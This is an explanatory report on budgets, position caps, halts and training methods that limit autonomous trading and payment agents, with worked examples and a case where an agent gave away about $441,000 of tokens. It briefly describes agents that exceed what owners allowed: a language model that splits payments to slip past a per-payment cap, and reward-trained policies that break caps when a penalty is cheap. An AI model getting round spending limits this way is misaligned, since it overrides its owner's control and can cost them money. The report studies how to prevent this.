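# Spending and Risk Limits for Autonomous Agents That Trade and Pay

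## Agents that trade and pay, and why they are given limits

An autonomous trading or payment agent is a program that chooses and carries out orders or payments without a person approving each one. Banks and funds have run automated trading programs for decades, many of them using rules people wrote by hand. A learned agent's behaviour comes from training instead. Since the spring of 2026, ordinary customers in the United States have been able to link a learned agent to a brokerage account or a credit card at a large retail broker. Owners and brokers limit how much such an agent may spend, hold or lose over a period such as a trading day.

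### One cycle of an agent

An agent repeats a short cycle. It reads data, decides what to do, and sends a payment or an order (an instruction to a broker to buy or sell a stated amount of something). The result becomes part of the data for the next round. *Trading with your agent*, from the US retail broker Robinhood, lists tools for these steps. One fetches current prices and the previous day's close, one returns the account's value and buying power, one simulates an order and returns warnings, one places the order, and one reports what happened to it.

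A user might tell an agent to buy 100 dollars of a certain share every time its price falls 2 per cent or more in a day, which is close to a sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent fetches the price, finds it 2.3 per cent below the previous close, checks that the account has 100 dollars to spend and places the order. Ten minutes later it repeats these steps, and the price is still down 2.3 per cent. Unless the agent looks up its earlier order and reads "every time" as "once a day", it buys another 100 dollars' worth, and it may keep buying until the money runs out.

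One of the two main kinds of learned agent is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It is a mathematical function that takes in numbers (recent prices, current holdings, cash, time left in the day) and outputs an action, such as "buy 50 shares". Its developer runs it through thousands of historical or simulated days, scores each day with a reward, typically profit less costs, and adjusts the function so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The policy cannot read text, so a developer who wants it to respect a limit has to build that limit into the inputs, the reward or the list of permitted actions.

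A language model connected to a broker's tools receives instructions, news and price data as text and produces text that can include requests to run a tool. The connection usually goes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. The owner can change the agent's behaviour with one sentence, which is convenient but leaves a good deal to interpretation. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. In practice, the model determines what counts as dramatic and how far to reduce exposure.

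The two sorts overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to adapt language models to trading. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, that both differ from older forecasting models in having a closed loop. An agent produces the trade itself, whereas a forecasting model predicts a price or return that something else turns into a trade.

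### Positions, borrowed money and the value of the account

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an agent has an account with 10,000 dollars in cash and its episode is one trading day. An episode is the period over which activity counts toward a limit before the limit resets. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means one run from start to end.

Suppose the agent buys 100 shares at 50 dollars each. It now has a long position, which gains when the price rises and can lose at most the 5,000 dollars it paid. To take a short position instead, the agent borrows 100 shares, sells them at 50 dollars each and has to buy them back later. It makes 1,000 dollars if the price falls to 40 dollars and loses 3,000 dollars if the price rises to 80. The possible loss on a short position is unlimited because a share price has no upper bound.

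Leverage means controlling a position larger than one's own money. If the agent has 10,000 dollars, borrows another 10,000 from the broker and buys 20,000 dollars of shares, the notional (the market value of what it controls) is twice the account, and a 5 per cent fall in the shares takes 10 per cent off the account. The broker protects its loan by requiring margin, a minimum amount of the customer's own money behind the position. If the requirement is a quarter of the position's value, the account reaches the minimum when the shares have fallen by one third, to 13,333 dollars, because the loan stays at 10,000 dollars. Below that, the broker demands more money and can sell the shares if none arrives.

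All of this depends on marking to market, which means valuing each position at its current price whether or not it has been sold. In the earlier example of 100 shares bought at 50 dollars without borrowing, the shares trade at 47 at noon, so the account is worth 9,700 dollars, with 5,000 in cash and 4,700 in shares. The 300 dollar loss counts even though the agent has sold nothing. An account can therefore cross a limit on losses, or on the size of a holding, without the agent doing anything.

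### Which companies let agents trade

Robinhood announced two products on 27 May 2026. At the launch, Robinhood (2026) described one of them, Agentic Trading, as a service that lets a customer connect an outside agent to a dedicated account, where the agent can use only the money deposited there. The agent can read the customer's other Robinhood accounts but cannot trade in them. Agents could trade only shares at first, but Robinhood had added options and crypto by its second-quarter results. According to a November review by Finder, a consumer comparison site, agents still could not trade futures, event contracts or options orders that combine several contracts. Agents also cannot short shares.

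The other product is a virtual credit card. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the service supplies only the card number, so the agent has to find the goods and get to the checkout itself. Customers approve each purchase unless they turn approvals off, in which case they must set a monthly limit. Fortune (2026) reported that Stripe and Ramp, two payment firms, also offer virtual cards for agents.

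On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced a version for people who have no agent of their own. The customer picks a model inside the app, opens a dedicated account and types instructions. By default, the customer must approve every trade manually, but they can switch this off. A later copy of Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops, a feature for standing instructions that run round the clock, as coming soon.

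The same announcement reported over 150,000 customers with agentic accounts and almost 30 million uses of Robinhood's tools a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gave the second number as transactions, which is very unlikely to be right because most of the tools only read data. Finder cites a later count from Robinhood of about 200,000 customers and more than 1.6 billion dollars of trading since the launch. Even if that total covered only one month, 30 million trades a day would average less than two dollars each. The total is also roughly 8,000 dollars per customer, so these are small accounts, and a 10,000 dollar case is plausible.

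Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, followed on 11 June. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes a separate account that an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can use to trade crypto and pay for services once the user has set spending limits. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* reports that agents could make only spot trades (purchases and sales for immediate delivery) at launch, with shares and prediction markets due within weeks. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that in November Coinbase added caps on trade size and an automatic stop after losses.

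Other brokers differ mostly in how much they let agents do on their own. Public, a US broker, has offered its in-house agents to all users since August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027*. These agents can run a recurring strategy. Webull accepts outside agents and, unlike Robinhood, lets them trade futures. Charles Schwab is more cautious. Its *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* describes a pilot in which selected clients can place trades through Claude, with the client "in-the-loop".

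It is less clear what Interactive Brokers allows. NerdWallet found that the broker's IBot assistant was limited to one-time actions, but Chen (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries*, reported in December that eligible clients can authorise agents to trade shares and options without confirming each order. The two reports may well describe separate products.

A program that needs a customer's approval for each trade only proposes trades. It becomes an agent in the sense used here when the customer turns approval off. Professional trading desks seem to be in less of a hurry to use such agents. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders interviewed in November pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Retail customers have only an app's settings to control an agent, without the risk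 department that a trading firm would have to watch it.

### Four questions that a limit can answer

Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and its terms make the customer responsible for losses. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, raised related concerns in its 2026 oversight report. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA was concerned that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that a badly tuned reward function might push them towards decisions that hurt investors. An owner who cannot check each decision can still limit the decisions' combined effect. There are four ways to do this, and people often call them all "limits" without distinguishing between them.

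| Question | Kind of limit | Setting in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| How much may the agent spend? | Budget | 100 dollars a day in trading costs, data and other charges |
| How much may it hold? | Position cap | 5,000 dollars in any one share |
| How much may it lose? | Halt | No further orders once the account is 300 dollars below its opening value |
| How likely may a large loss be? | Value-at-risk limit | A loss above 250 dollars on no more than one day in a hundred |

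An agent can stay within one of these limits and still break another. Suppose it buys and sells 5,000 dollars of a share forty times in a day, and each round trip costs 5 dollars because the buying price is always slightly above the selling price. It never holds more than its cap allows. If the share price doesn't change, forty round trips would lose 200 dollars, too little to trigger the halt. Only the budget would catch the problem, after the twentieth round trip.

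Without the position cap, the agent could put all 10,000 dollars into one company's shares with a single order. It would have spent almost nothing and lost nothing, so it would still be within its budget and would not trigger the halt. If the company then issued bad news and the next available price was 30 per cent lower, the account would lose 3,000 dollars, ten times the threshold, before the halt could act.

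An agent costs money even when it trades well, so its spending deserves more attention than it tends to get. Robinhood charges for using most of its models, and the data services it sells alongside them cost 5 to 30 dollars a month each. A 30 dollar monthly subscription costs 3.6 per cent of a 10,000 dollar account each year. Research does not always account for costs either. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, only 47 included explicit transaction costs.

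The limit in the last row of the table relies on an estimate, while the others use quantities that a program can read off the account, such as money spent, shares held and losses so far. The chance of a loss above 250 dollars is usually estimated from past prices, and two competent people can compute different values for the same holdings. The limit also does not cap the size of the loss on the one day in a hundred when the loss may exceed 250 dollars.

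### Hard and soft limits

Each of the four limits can be hard or soft. With a hard limit, a program outside the agent checks each order before it reaches the market (a pre-trade check) and refuses any that breaks the limit, whatever the agent's reasons. The News International lists caps on order size, blocked withdrawals and a ban on leveraged trades among the restrictions that are becoming standard. The dedicated account is also a hard limit. It is crude but effective, because an agent that holds only shares it has paid for in full cannot lose more than its owner deposited.

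A soft limit influences the agent or informs somebody, but the order can still go through. Robinhood's card has both hard and soft limits. One of its sample instructions asks an agent to buy a dog toy "for no more than $30". Suppose the card has a monthly limit of $200, and the agent overlooks the delivery charge and pays $45. The purchase succeeds because the $30 limit was only in the instruction. The customer can also ask to be notified when a purchase exceeds a chosen amount, which can help prevent a repeat of the mistake but comes too late to stop the first one.

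Warnings are soft limits in the same way. Robinhood lists separate tools for simulating an order and placing it, and an agent that places an order without simulating it first never receives the warning. Manual approval is more difficult to classify. It is formally a hard limit, since no order proceeds without the customer's tap, but a customer who approves forty requests a day is probably not reading them.

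For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the usual soft limit is a penalty in the reward. The developer might score each day as

reward = profit − λ × (dollars held above the cap),

where λ (lambda) sets the price of a breach. With λ at 0.01, each dollar over the 5,000 dollar cap costs the agent one cent of reward. If training has shown that an extra dollar in the market earns two cents on certain days, the policy that scores best will break the cap on those days. The penalty has turned the limit into a fee.

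Soft limits are still useful alongside hard ones. Suppose the agent in the running case holds 4,800 dollars of one company's shares and tries to buy 1,000 dollars more. The pre-trade check refuses the whole order, and an agent that doesn't know the cap may send it again. If its instructions or inputs also include the cap, the agent can order 200 dollars' worth and stay within the limit.

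## Spending budgets: what is counted, and over what period

The agent in the running case has a budget of 100 dollars a day for trading costs, data and other charges. A program cannot enforce this budget until somebody decides which amounts go into the total, when the day begins and ends, and whether a charge counts when the agent places an order, when someone approves the payment or when the money moves. Two budgets of 100 dollars a day can allow very different amounts of activity if they differ on these points.

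### The quantity

Suppose the agent buys 100 dollars' worth of a share and sells it again, ten times in one day. The share's price does not move, but the gap between the buying and selling prices costs the agent 20 cents each time.

| Quantity counted | Total after ten round trips | Effect of a 100 dollar budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for purchases | 1,000 dollars | The agent can buy once |
| Turnover (purchases plus sales) | About 2,000 dollars | The agent can buy once and then cannot sell |
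| Trading loss | 2 dollars | The agent can make 500 round trips |

The turnover budget leaves the agent unable to sell its shares, so a developer who uses one should exempt sales that reduce a holding. Turnover is still worth measuring, because a sudden jump can reveal an agent caught in a loop well before the losses become large. Another option is to subtract sales from purchases. The total then rises to about 100 dollars with each purchase and falls to almost zero with each sale, so the budget works much like a position cap.

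A budget that counted only the fees on the broker's statement might record nothing here, since many US brokers charge no commission on shares. To count the 2 dollars, a program has to compare the price of each trade with the midpoint between the buying and selling prices at the time of the order. If the midpoint is 50 dollars and the agent pays 50.05 dollars for each of two shares, the trading cost is 10 cents.

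The agent's own computing also costs money. A language model's provider typically charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so the agent incurs charges even on days when it decides to do nothing. If it wakes every ten minutes during a trading day of six and a half hours, it runs 39 cycles. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents a cycle, that is about 2 dollars a day, or roughly 490 dollars over a year of 252 trading days, almost 5 per cent of the account. The price per cycle may also rise during the day if the agent rereads a growing record of its actions. Refused orders add to the bill because the model must run again for each new attempt.

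The cost of running the agent's model usually falls outside a payment system's budget, since the owner pays the model's provider directly, so it needs its own ceiling. If the computing budget runs out while the agent holds 5,000 dollars of shares, the agent stops and nothing manages the shares. The owner can reserve enough of the computing budget for the agent to close its positions, or leave that job to a simple program that needs no model.

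### When an amount counts

A US share trade normally settles one business day after the agent makes it, which is when the shares and cash change hands. A one-day budget that counted settled cash would therefore show nothing spent until the day was over.

Counting each trade when it happens is better, but it leaves out orders that are still waiting. The agent could place twenty orders, each to buy 100 dollars of a different share if its price falls by 2 per cent, without using any of its budget. If the whole market drops, all twenty orders go through together and the agent has spent 2,000 dollars. The safest method is to reserve the full amount when the agent places the order and release whatever it does not use. Orders that never go through then tie up part of the budget for a while, which seems acceptable.

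Card payments have a similar gap between authorisation, when the card issuer agrees to a charge and holds the money, and settlement. *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, from Dakota, which provides payment accounts and digital wallets to businesses, lists the states a card payment can pass through. Some charges settle with no earlier authorisation, and others settle for more than the authorised amount. If a shop authorises 80 dollars and later collects 95, a budget that counts authorisations misses 15 dollars. The program can add the 15 dollars afterwards, but by then the agent may have spent the rest of the budget. An owner who cannot afford more than 100 dollars should set the card budget somewhat lower.

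For payments from its wallets, Dakota also subtracts the agent's scheduled payments. Its sample account shows 4,500 dollars spent in July, another 1,000 scheduled and 14,500 left, which implies a ceiling of 20,000. The amount left is only advisory, since another payment can use it up after the agent checks it and before the agent pays.

### Calendar days, rolling windows and sessions

An agent with a budget of 1,000 dollars per calendar day can spend 1,000 dollars at 23:58 and another 1,000 at 00:02, a total of 2,000 dollars in four minutes, without exceeding either day's budget. This matters mostly for crypto and purchases, which continue overnight, because regular trading in US shares ends hours before midnight.

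A rolling window removes the reset. Before each payment the program checks that

(amount spent in the previous 24 hours) + (new payment) ≤ 1,000 dollars.

Under a rolling 24-hour limit of 1,000 dollars, an agent that spends the full amount at 23:58 can't spend again until 23:58 the next day. The program needs to store the time of every payment, and the owner may find it harder to tell at a glance how much is left. A rolling window also doesn't limit how fast the agent spends, so the agent can still spend the whole 1,000 dollars in one minute. An owner who wants time to notice a mistake can add a second limit over a shorter window, such as 200 dollars an hour.

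Dakota uses calendar periods. Owners can choose a daily, weekly or monthly window, or a lifetime cap. Under the monthly limit of 20,000 dollars in its sample account, an agent could spend 40,000 dollars in the days around the end of a month. When an owner raises or lowers a limit, earlier spending still counts against the new figure. Owners cannot later change the window. Dakota explains that its spending records have no window label and that a change would reassign every past payment to a different period.

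Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, ties the budget to a session instead of a date. The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* has a total budget of 100 dollars and expires after 60 minutes. Before the agent starts, the developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe's Privy and creates the session. When the agent requests something on the web that costs money, such as a data feed, the seller's server replies with the code "402 Payment Required". According to TechInformed, the AWS service handles the negotiation, pays in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) and delivers proof of payment without interrupting the agent. AWS denies further payments once the session expires or the agent has spent the total.

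The total is optional, and it is the only spending limit a session can have. AWS's *SessionLimits* has no field for a cap on each payment, so one mistaken payment can use the full 100 dollars. Each new session also gets a new allowance. AWS offers a setting that automatically creates or reuses sessions with a default limit. A program that opened a new 60-minute session whenever the last one expired would use seven in a trading day and could spend 700 dollars, so a session budget limits a day's spending only if something outside the agent also limits the number of sessions.

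### Splitting

A cap on each payment does not limit the total. An agent limited to 100 dollars per payment can spend 1,000 dollars in ten payments. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a language model that receives an error message about a 100 dollar maximum may well treat it as a technical obstacle and try again with smaller amounts, as it would if an upload were too large.

Splitting a large trade into smaller orders is often good practice, because one large order can push the price against the buyer. A cap on order size therefore mainly protects the owner against a single bad order, such as one with an extra zero. The owner also needs a limit on total spending over some period.

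Limiting the number of payments limits total spending only if each payment is also capped. Ten payments of at most 100 dollars come to at most 1,000 dollars. Per-payee caps don't limit the total by themselves either. An agent that may pay each recipient 500 dollars a month can pay forty recipients 20,000 dollars. Dakota offers both per-payee and agent-wide caps, and warns that a program that reads only the per-payee caps could schedule payments that exceed the agent-wide one. If the owner changes the type of payee that the agent may pay, Dakota requires the new rule to include an agent-wide cap.

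### A budget as a signed mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for payments by agents, in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* reports that Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The protocol records the owner's permission in a mandate, a digitally signed document that the other parties to a payment can verify. Suppose the agent in the running case wants market data that costs 30 dollars a month. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps for a purchase made while the owner is away:

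1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate. It names the data seller and permits up to 30 dollars per payment, one payment a month, twelve payments and 360 dollars in total.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model, shows the draft to the owner for approval. The signed mandate includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
3. The seller prepares and signs an order with a price.
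4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for the exact amount. A cryptographic fingerprint ties it to that one order.
5. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the closed mandate against every condition in the open one. If they all hold, it releases a payment credential. Otherwise it returns an error.
6. The seller's payment processor takes the money and sends a receipt.

The checks have to run in ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of a company's communication, so a persuasive message from the agent should not change their results.

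AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires that the requested amount plus the amounts of all earlier closed mandates not exceed the maximum. The new amount is added to the total as soon as the payment is approved, so an agent cannot use the delay before settlement to overspend. The rule has no step for subtracting refunds or failed payments from the total, so those amounts continue to reduce what the agent can spend.

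The budget covers the mandate's whole life. If an owner sets it to 30 dollars, intending a monthly allowance, and the agent spends it all in the first month, the agent can't pay for anything in the second. The frequency setting doesn't create an allowance either, because it only controls the time between payments. With the conditions AP2 defines, an owner who wanted to give an agent 100 dollars a day for any number of payments would have to sign a new on-demand mandate every day, with a total of 100 dollars and an expiry at the end of that day.

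A budget could also go wrong if two programs interpret its units differently. AP2 defines the range for a single payment in whole cents, and one sample mandate follows this definition with a maximum of 20000, or 200 dollars. Another example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. The definition of the budget field specifies a currency but doesn't mention cents, and its example is 1000.00. If an owner's software wrote 100000 to mean 1,000 dollars in cents and the checking program read it as dollars, the agent would have a budget of 100,000 dollars.

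AP2 also tries to prevent an agent from using one mandate for several purchases. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another unless it has received a rejection. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol elsewhere treats an agent as a potential attacker. The rule is therefore only a soft limit unless one of the companies in the chain keeps count. FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' payments before they go ahead, records AP2's budget and frequency conditions but does not yet enforce them, according to its documentation, which says enforcement is planned. A short expiry reduces the potential damage. AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandate for 200 dollars lasts an hour.

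### Cards, store profiles and shared budgets

A virtual card can enforce a budget without a new protocol, because the card system can already refuse a charge. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a single-use card restricted by amount, currency and merchant. The agent requests the card, explains the purchase and waits for the customer to approve it in Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. To split a purchase, an agent would need a new card and a new approval for each part. Stripe planned to add spending limits so that customers need not approve every request. Once it does, the cards will also need a cap on their combined spending, like the monthly limit on Robinhood's card.

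FIS, a large payments processor, called in October for cards made specifically for agents, with spending limits, lists of permitted merchants and automatic expiry (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). A merchant list can block fraudulent payments that fall within the budget. A 200 dollar limit stops an agent from spending 201 dollars, but not from paying a fraudster 150 dollars.

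Walmart announced Agent Profiles on 21 October and planned to launch it in November. A customer registers each AI assistant as a separate profile and either approves every purchase or sets a spending limit. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* gives 50, 100 and 200 dollars as example limits. CNA's article of the same title adds that agents cannot access the customer's card data and that the customer can revoke an agent's access at any time. Neither report gives a period for these limits. A limit of 200 dollars a month would allow at most 2,400 dollars a year, but a limit of 200 dollars per order would not cap the total.

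Separate profiles make it easy to see which assistant bought what, but they raise the total that the assistants can spend. A customer with three assistants and a 200 dollar limit on each has agreed to 600 dollars of spending, perhaps without noticing. Limits on AWS sessions and AP2 mandates add up in the same way. The owner can divide one budget into fixed shares, but then one agent may run out while another has money it doesn't need. Checking every agent's payments against a single shared total avoids that problem, but one busy agent can then spend the whole budget before the others start.

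### Costs that arrive after the episode

A daily budget can miss most of what an agent commits to spend. If the agent signs up for the data service on Monday, only the first 30 dollars count against Monday's budget, because the next eleven payments fall on other days. Dakota likewise charges a scheduled payment to the month in which it is due. This records each month's spending accurately but doesn't show the full commitment when the agent makes it. Counting the full 360 dollars on Monday would exceed the agent's 100 dollar budget, so the subscription would need the owner's approval, which is probably the right result for a year-long contract. Cancelling the card afterwards may stop the payments without ending the contract.

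An agent that has fully paid for a holding will still incur a small cost when it sells. In the running example, buying and then selling 5,000 dollars of shares incurs 5 dollars in trading costs, about 2.50 of it at the sale. If the agent buys today and sells tomorrow, the selling cost counts against tomorrow's budget even though it results from today's purchase. A developer can avoid this by charging the whole 5 dollars to the budget at the time of purchase.

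Short sales are much harder to fit into a spending budget. An agent that sells 1,000 dollars of shares short receives cash, so a budget that counts only money going out records no spending. If the shares open 20 per cent higher the next morning, buying them back costs 1,200 dollars. The program could reserve money for this when the agent sells, but no reserve is certain to be enough, because the possible loss has no upper limit. An owner who relies on a spending budget should forbid short sales, as Robinhood does for agents, or limit them with a position cap.

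### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 Nik Pash, a software developer, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding about 50,000 dollars, an account on X and access to trading tools. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a crypto token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and put 5 per cent of the supply into its wallet. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who asked for money on X.

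In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) explained how the habit went wrong. The agent's session crashed because a tool name in one message exceeded a 200-character limit. He started a new session and told the agent to catch up from its old conversations. It relearned the habit but not the fact that it already held about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens. When a man asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) for his uncle's tetanus treatment, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent him all of them.

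The tokens were worth about $441,000 at the market price according to SolanaFloor, or $450,000 according to Pash. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. The publicity led to more trading in the token, and Pash said the fees from it had brought the agent's wallet to over $300,000 by the end of the day.

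Several plausible limits would have let the transfer through. A 1,000 dollar budget for purchases would have counted only the 300 dollars the agent had just spent, and a budget for payments in SOL would not have counted a transfer of LOBSTAR. Valuing the tokens at what the agent had paid for them would also have failed, since nearly all of them had been free. The size of Pash's deposit did not limit the loss either, because strangers had added far more to the wallet than he had.

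A cap on the market value of anything leaving the wallet, checked by a program outside the agent, would have stopped the transfer. With a cap of 500 dollars per transfer, the program would have refused it whether the tokens were valued at 441,000 dollars or at the 40,000 dollars they sold for. The program should also have refused if it could not find a price. Dakota follows this rule when its system cannot read an amount, and treats the budget as having nothing left.

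The agent believed the tokens were worth 300 dollars, so after the refusal it might have tried again in smaller batches. About 880 transfers of 500 dollars would have emptied the wallet. A limit of 1,000 dollars in any 24 hours would have stopped the agent after two of these transfers. The program would have had to store the running total outside the agent's conversation, because the crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance would also have erased its record of spending.

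## Training an agent to stay within a budget

A program outside the agent can block payments that exceed the budget, but it cannot make the agent spend well. If the agent in the running case spends its 100 dollars by eleven in the morning, the program blocks every later trade, however good. Training can teach an agent to spread its spending over the day and keep some money for better opportunities. The result depends on how the developer writes the budget into the training problem. The usual method lets an agent overspend on many days as long as it underspends on others.

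### Three ways to write the constraint

Researchers describe step-by-step choice as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state (for a trading agent, perhaps prices, holdings and the time), takes an action and receives a reward. The state then changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and a budget B for the total. The agent needs a policy that earns the highest expected reward over the H steps of an episode while the costs c₁, c₂, …, c_H satisfy a constraint such as one of these:

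| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expectation | E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ B |
| Chance | P(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Anytime | P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1 |

E is the average over many episodes, P is a probability, and δ (delta) is the share of episodes in which the owner tolerates overspending. Some researchers also limit a risk measure, such as the average cost of the worst episodes.

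With a budget of 100 dollars a day, the expectation constraint allows an agent to spend 180 dollars one day if it spends 20 on another. A chance constraint with δ at 5 per cent allows it to overspend by any amount on one day in twenty. The anytime constraint never allows it to overspend. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) argues that the anytime constraint is the natural choice wherever an agent uses up a resource, since a car with an empty tank stops even if it has enough fuel on average.

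If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so an agent that ends the day within its budget was within it all day. With refunds, an agent can exceed its budget during the day and still end within it. For example, an agent with a budget of 100 dollars that spends 130 and then gets 40 back ends the day at 90, but it broke the anytime constraint when the total passed 100.

### Two purchases and a budget of 100 dollars

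Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 dollars and can make two purchases, each worth 1 point to the agent's owner. The first costs 20 or 80 dollars with equal chance, and the agent learns which only after buying. The second always costs 50 dollars.

| Policy | Cost of an episode | Episodes over budget | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy both | 70 or 130 dollars | Half | 2 |
| Buy the second only if the first cost 20 | 70 or 80 dollars | None | 1.5 |
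| Buy only the first | 20 or 80 dollars | None | 1 |

Making both purchases costs exactly 100 dollars on average, so it is the best policy under the expectation constraint, but it overspends by 30 dollars half the time. The best policy under the anytime constraint is the one in the second row. A chance constraint is between the two in strictness. If the owner tolerates overspending in 10 per cent of episodes, the agent can make the second purchase in one in five of the cases where the first cost 80 dollars, which raises the average value to 1.6.

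Under an expectation constraint, no average budget above zero guarantees that the agent won't overspend. With an average budget of 75 dollars, the agent can earn 1.5 points on average by making the second purchase only after a cheap first one. It can earn the same reward at the same average cost by tossing a coin over the second purchase, but it then overspends in a quarter of episodes. The constraint allows both policies. With an average budget of 50 dollars, the agent can earn 1 point on average by making only the first purchase, or by making both purchases in half of all episodes and none in the rest. The latter policy still overspends in a quarter of episodes. McMahan and Zhu prove that even where a smaller budget does prevent overspending, the loss in value can be arbitrarily large.

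An outside check does not always repair a policy that learned from average costs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a budget of 0.5. One action always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The other costs 0 or 1 with equal chance and leads to a reward of 0.8. Both cost 0.5 on average, so training under a limit on expected cost favours the second. If a program then ends every episode that goes over budget, the agent collects the 0.8 only half the time and averages 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would have earned from the first action.

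### Adding the remaining budget to the state

To follow the second policy in the table, the agent has to know what the first purchase cost. A policy without past spending as an input must act the same way in both cases. If it ever makes the second purchase, it will sometimes overspend, so the anytime constraint rules out that purchase and the policy can earn only 1 point.

In practice, agents often can't tell how much of their budget is left, because a standard policy uses only the current state, and prices and holdings don't reveal how much the agent has spent on fees and data. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simpler case. An agent can go left, which earns a reward but uses one unit of budget, or go right, which ends the episode. It should go left until the budget is gone and then go right. A policy that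 doesn't track its spending has to go right immediately to be sure of staying within budget.

To keep an agent within its budget, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state. This number starts at the full budget and falls by each cost as it occurs, with rescaling when later costs count for less. The agent receives its usual reward until the number falls below zero, after which a large penalty replaces the reward. Because the method changes only the environment, it works with any standard learning algorithm. If a developer varies the starting budget across training episodes, the resulting policy works for a range of budgets, so an owner could lower the limit from $100 to $60 without retraining the agent.

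The penalty for overspending is infinite in theory but has to be finite in practice. Suppose the agent loses 100 points in total for overspending, and a purchase worth 1 point has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking the budget. The average penalty is half a point, so the agent still gains by buying. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the one with an infinite penalty as the finite penalty grows, but a trained policy may still take small risks of overspending.

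McMahan and Zhu remove unsafe actions instead of penalising them. Their method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one:

1. Begin with the starting state and nothing spent.
2. For each combination of state and amount spent, keep only the actions whose largest possible cost still fits within the budget.
3. Add every combination that those actions can lead to.
4. Repeat until the last step of the episode, then run any standard algorithm on the result, with no constraint.

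In the two-purchase case, the method allows the first purchase, which costs either 20 or 80 dollars, because even 80 is within the budget. It also allows the second purchase if the first cost 20 dollars, since the total would be 70, but removes it if the first cost 80, since the total would be 130. The best remaining policy earns 1.5 points.

The second step requires a known maximum cost for every action. A limit order to buy has one because it states the highest acceptable price. A market order, which accepts whatever price is available, has no known maximum, and neither does a short sale.

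An action may also commit the agent to later costs. With 3 dollars left in its budget, the agent in the running case can afford the 2.50 dollar cost of buying 5,000 dollars of shares, but not the same cost again when it sells them. Castellano and colleagues compute a minimal budget for each action, which covers its own worst possible cost plus any later costs the agent cannot avoid. If the agent must sell by the end of the day, the minimal budget for this purchase is 5 dollars. McMahan and Zhu show that checking one step at a time is enough when the agent can always choose an action that costs nothing.

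To cap spending in each episode, the program has to subtract what the agent actually paid. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds a budget to the state for agents that learn from recorded data, but its update for uncertain outcomes subtracts the expected cost of an action. Applied to the two purchases, that rule would leave 50 dollars after the first one whether it had cost 20 or 80, and the agent would then buy the second. The paper's guarantee applies to average spending, not to spending in each episode.

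### How hard the exact problem is

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. McMahan and Zhu show this by treating the knapsack problem as a special case, in which the agent takes or leaves an item with a known value and cost at each step, and the chosen items must fit within the budget. The problem is hard even with a single state, two actions and no uncertainty. With two or more budgets, just finding a policy that satisfies all of them can be NP-hard.

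This difficulty is manageable for one ordinary spending budget, because it comes from the number of different amounts the agent might have spent. A $100 budget has 101 possible levels in whole dollars and 10,001 in cents, which a computer can handle easily. Two such budgets in cents have about 100 million combinations. McMahan and Zhu also give faster methods that round the costs and may exceed the budget by a small chosen margin. An owner could set the budget slightly lower to absorb that margin.

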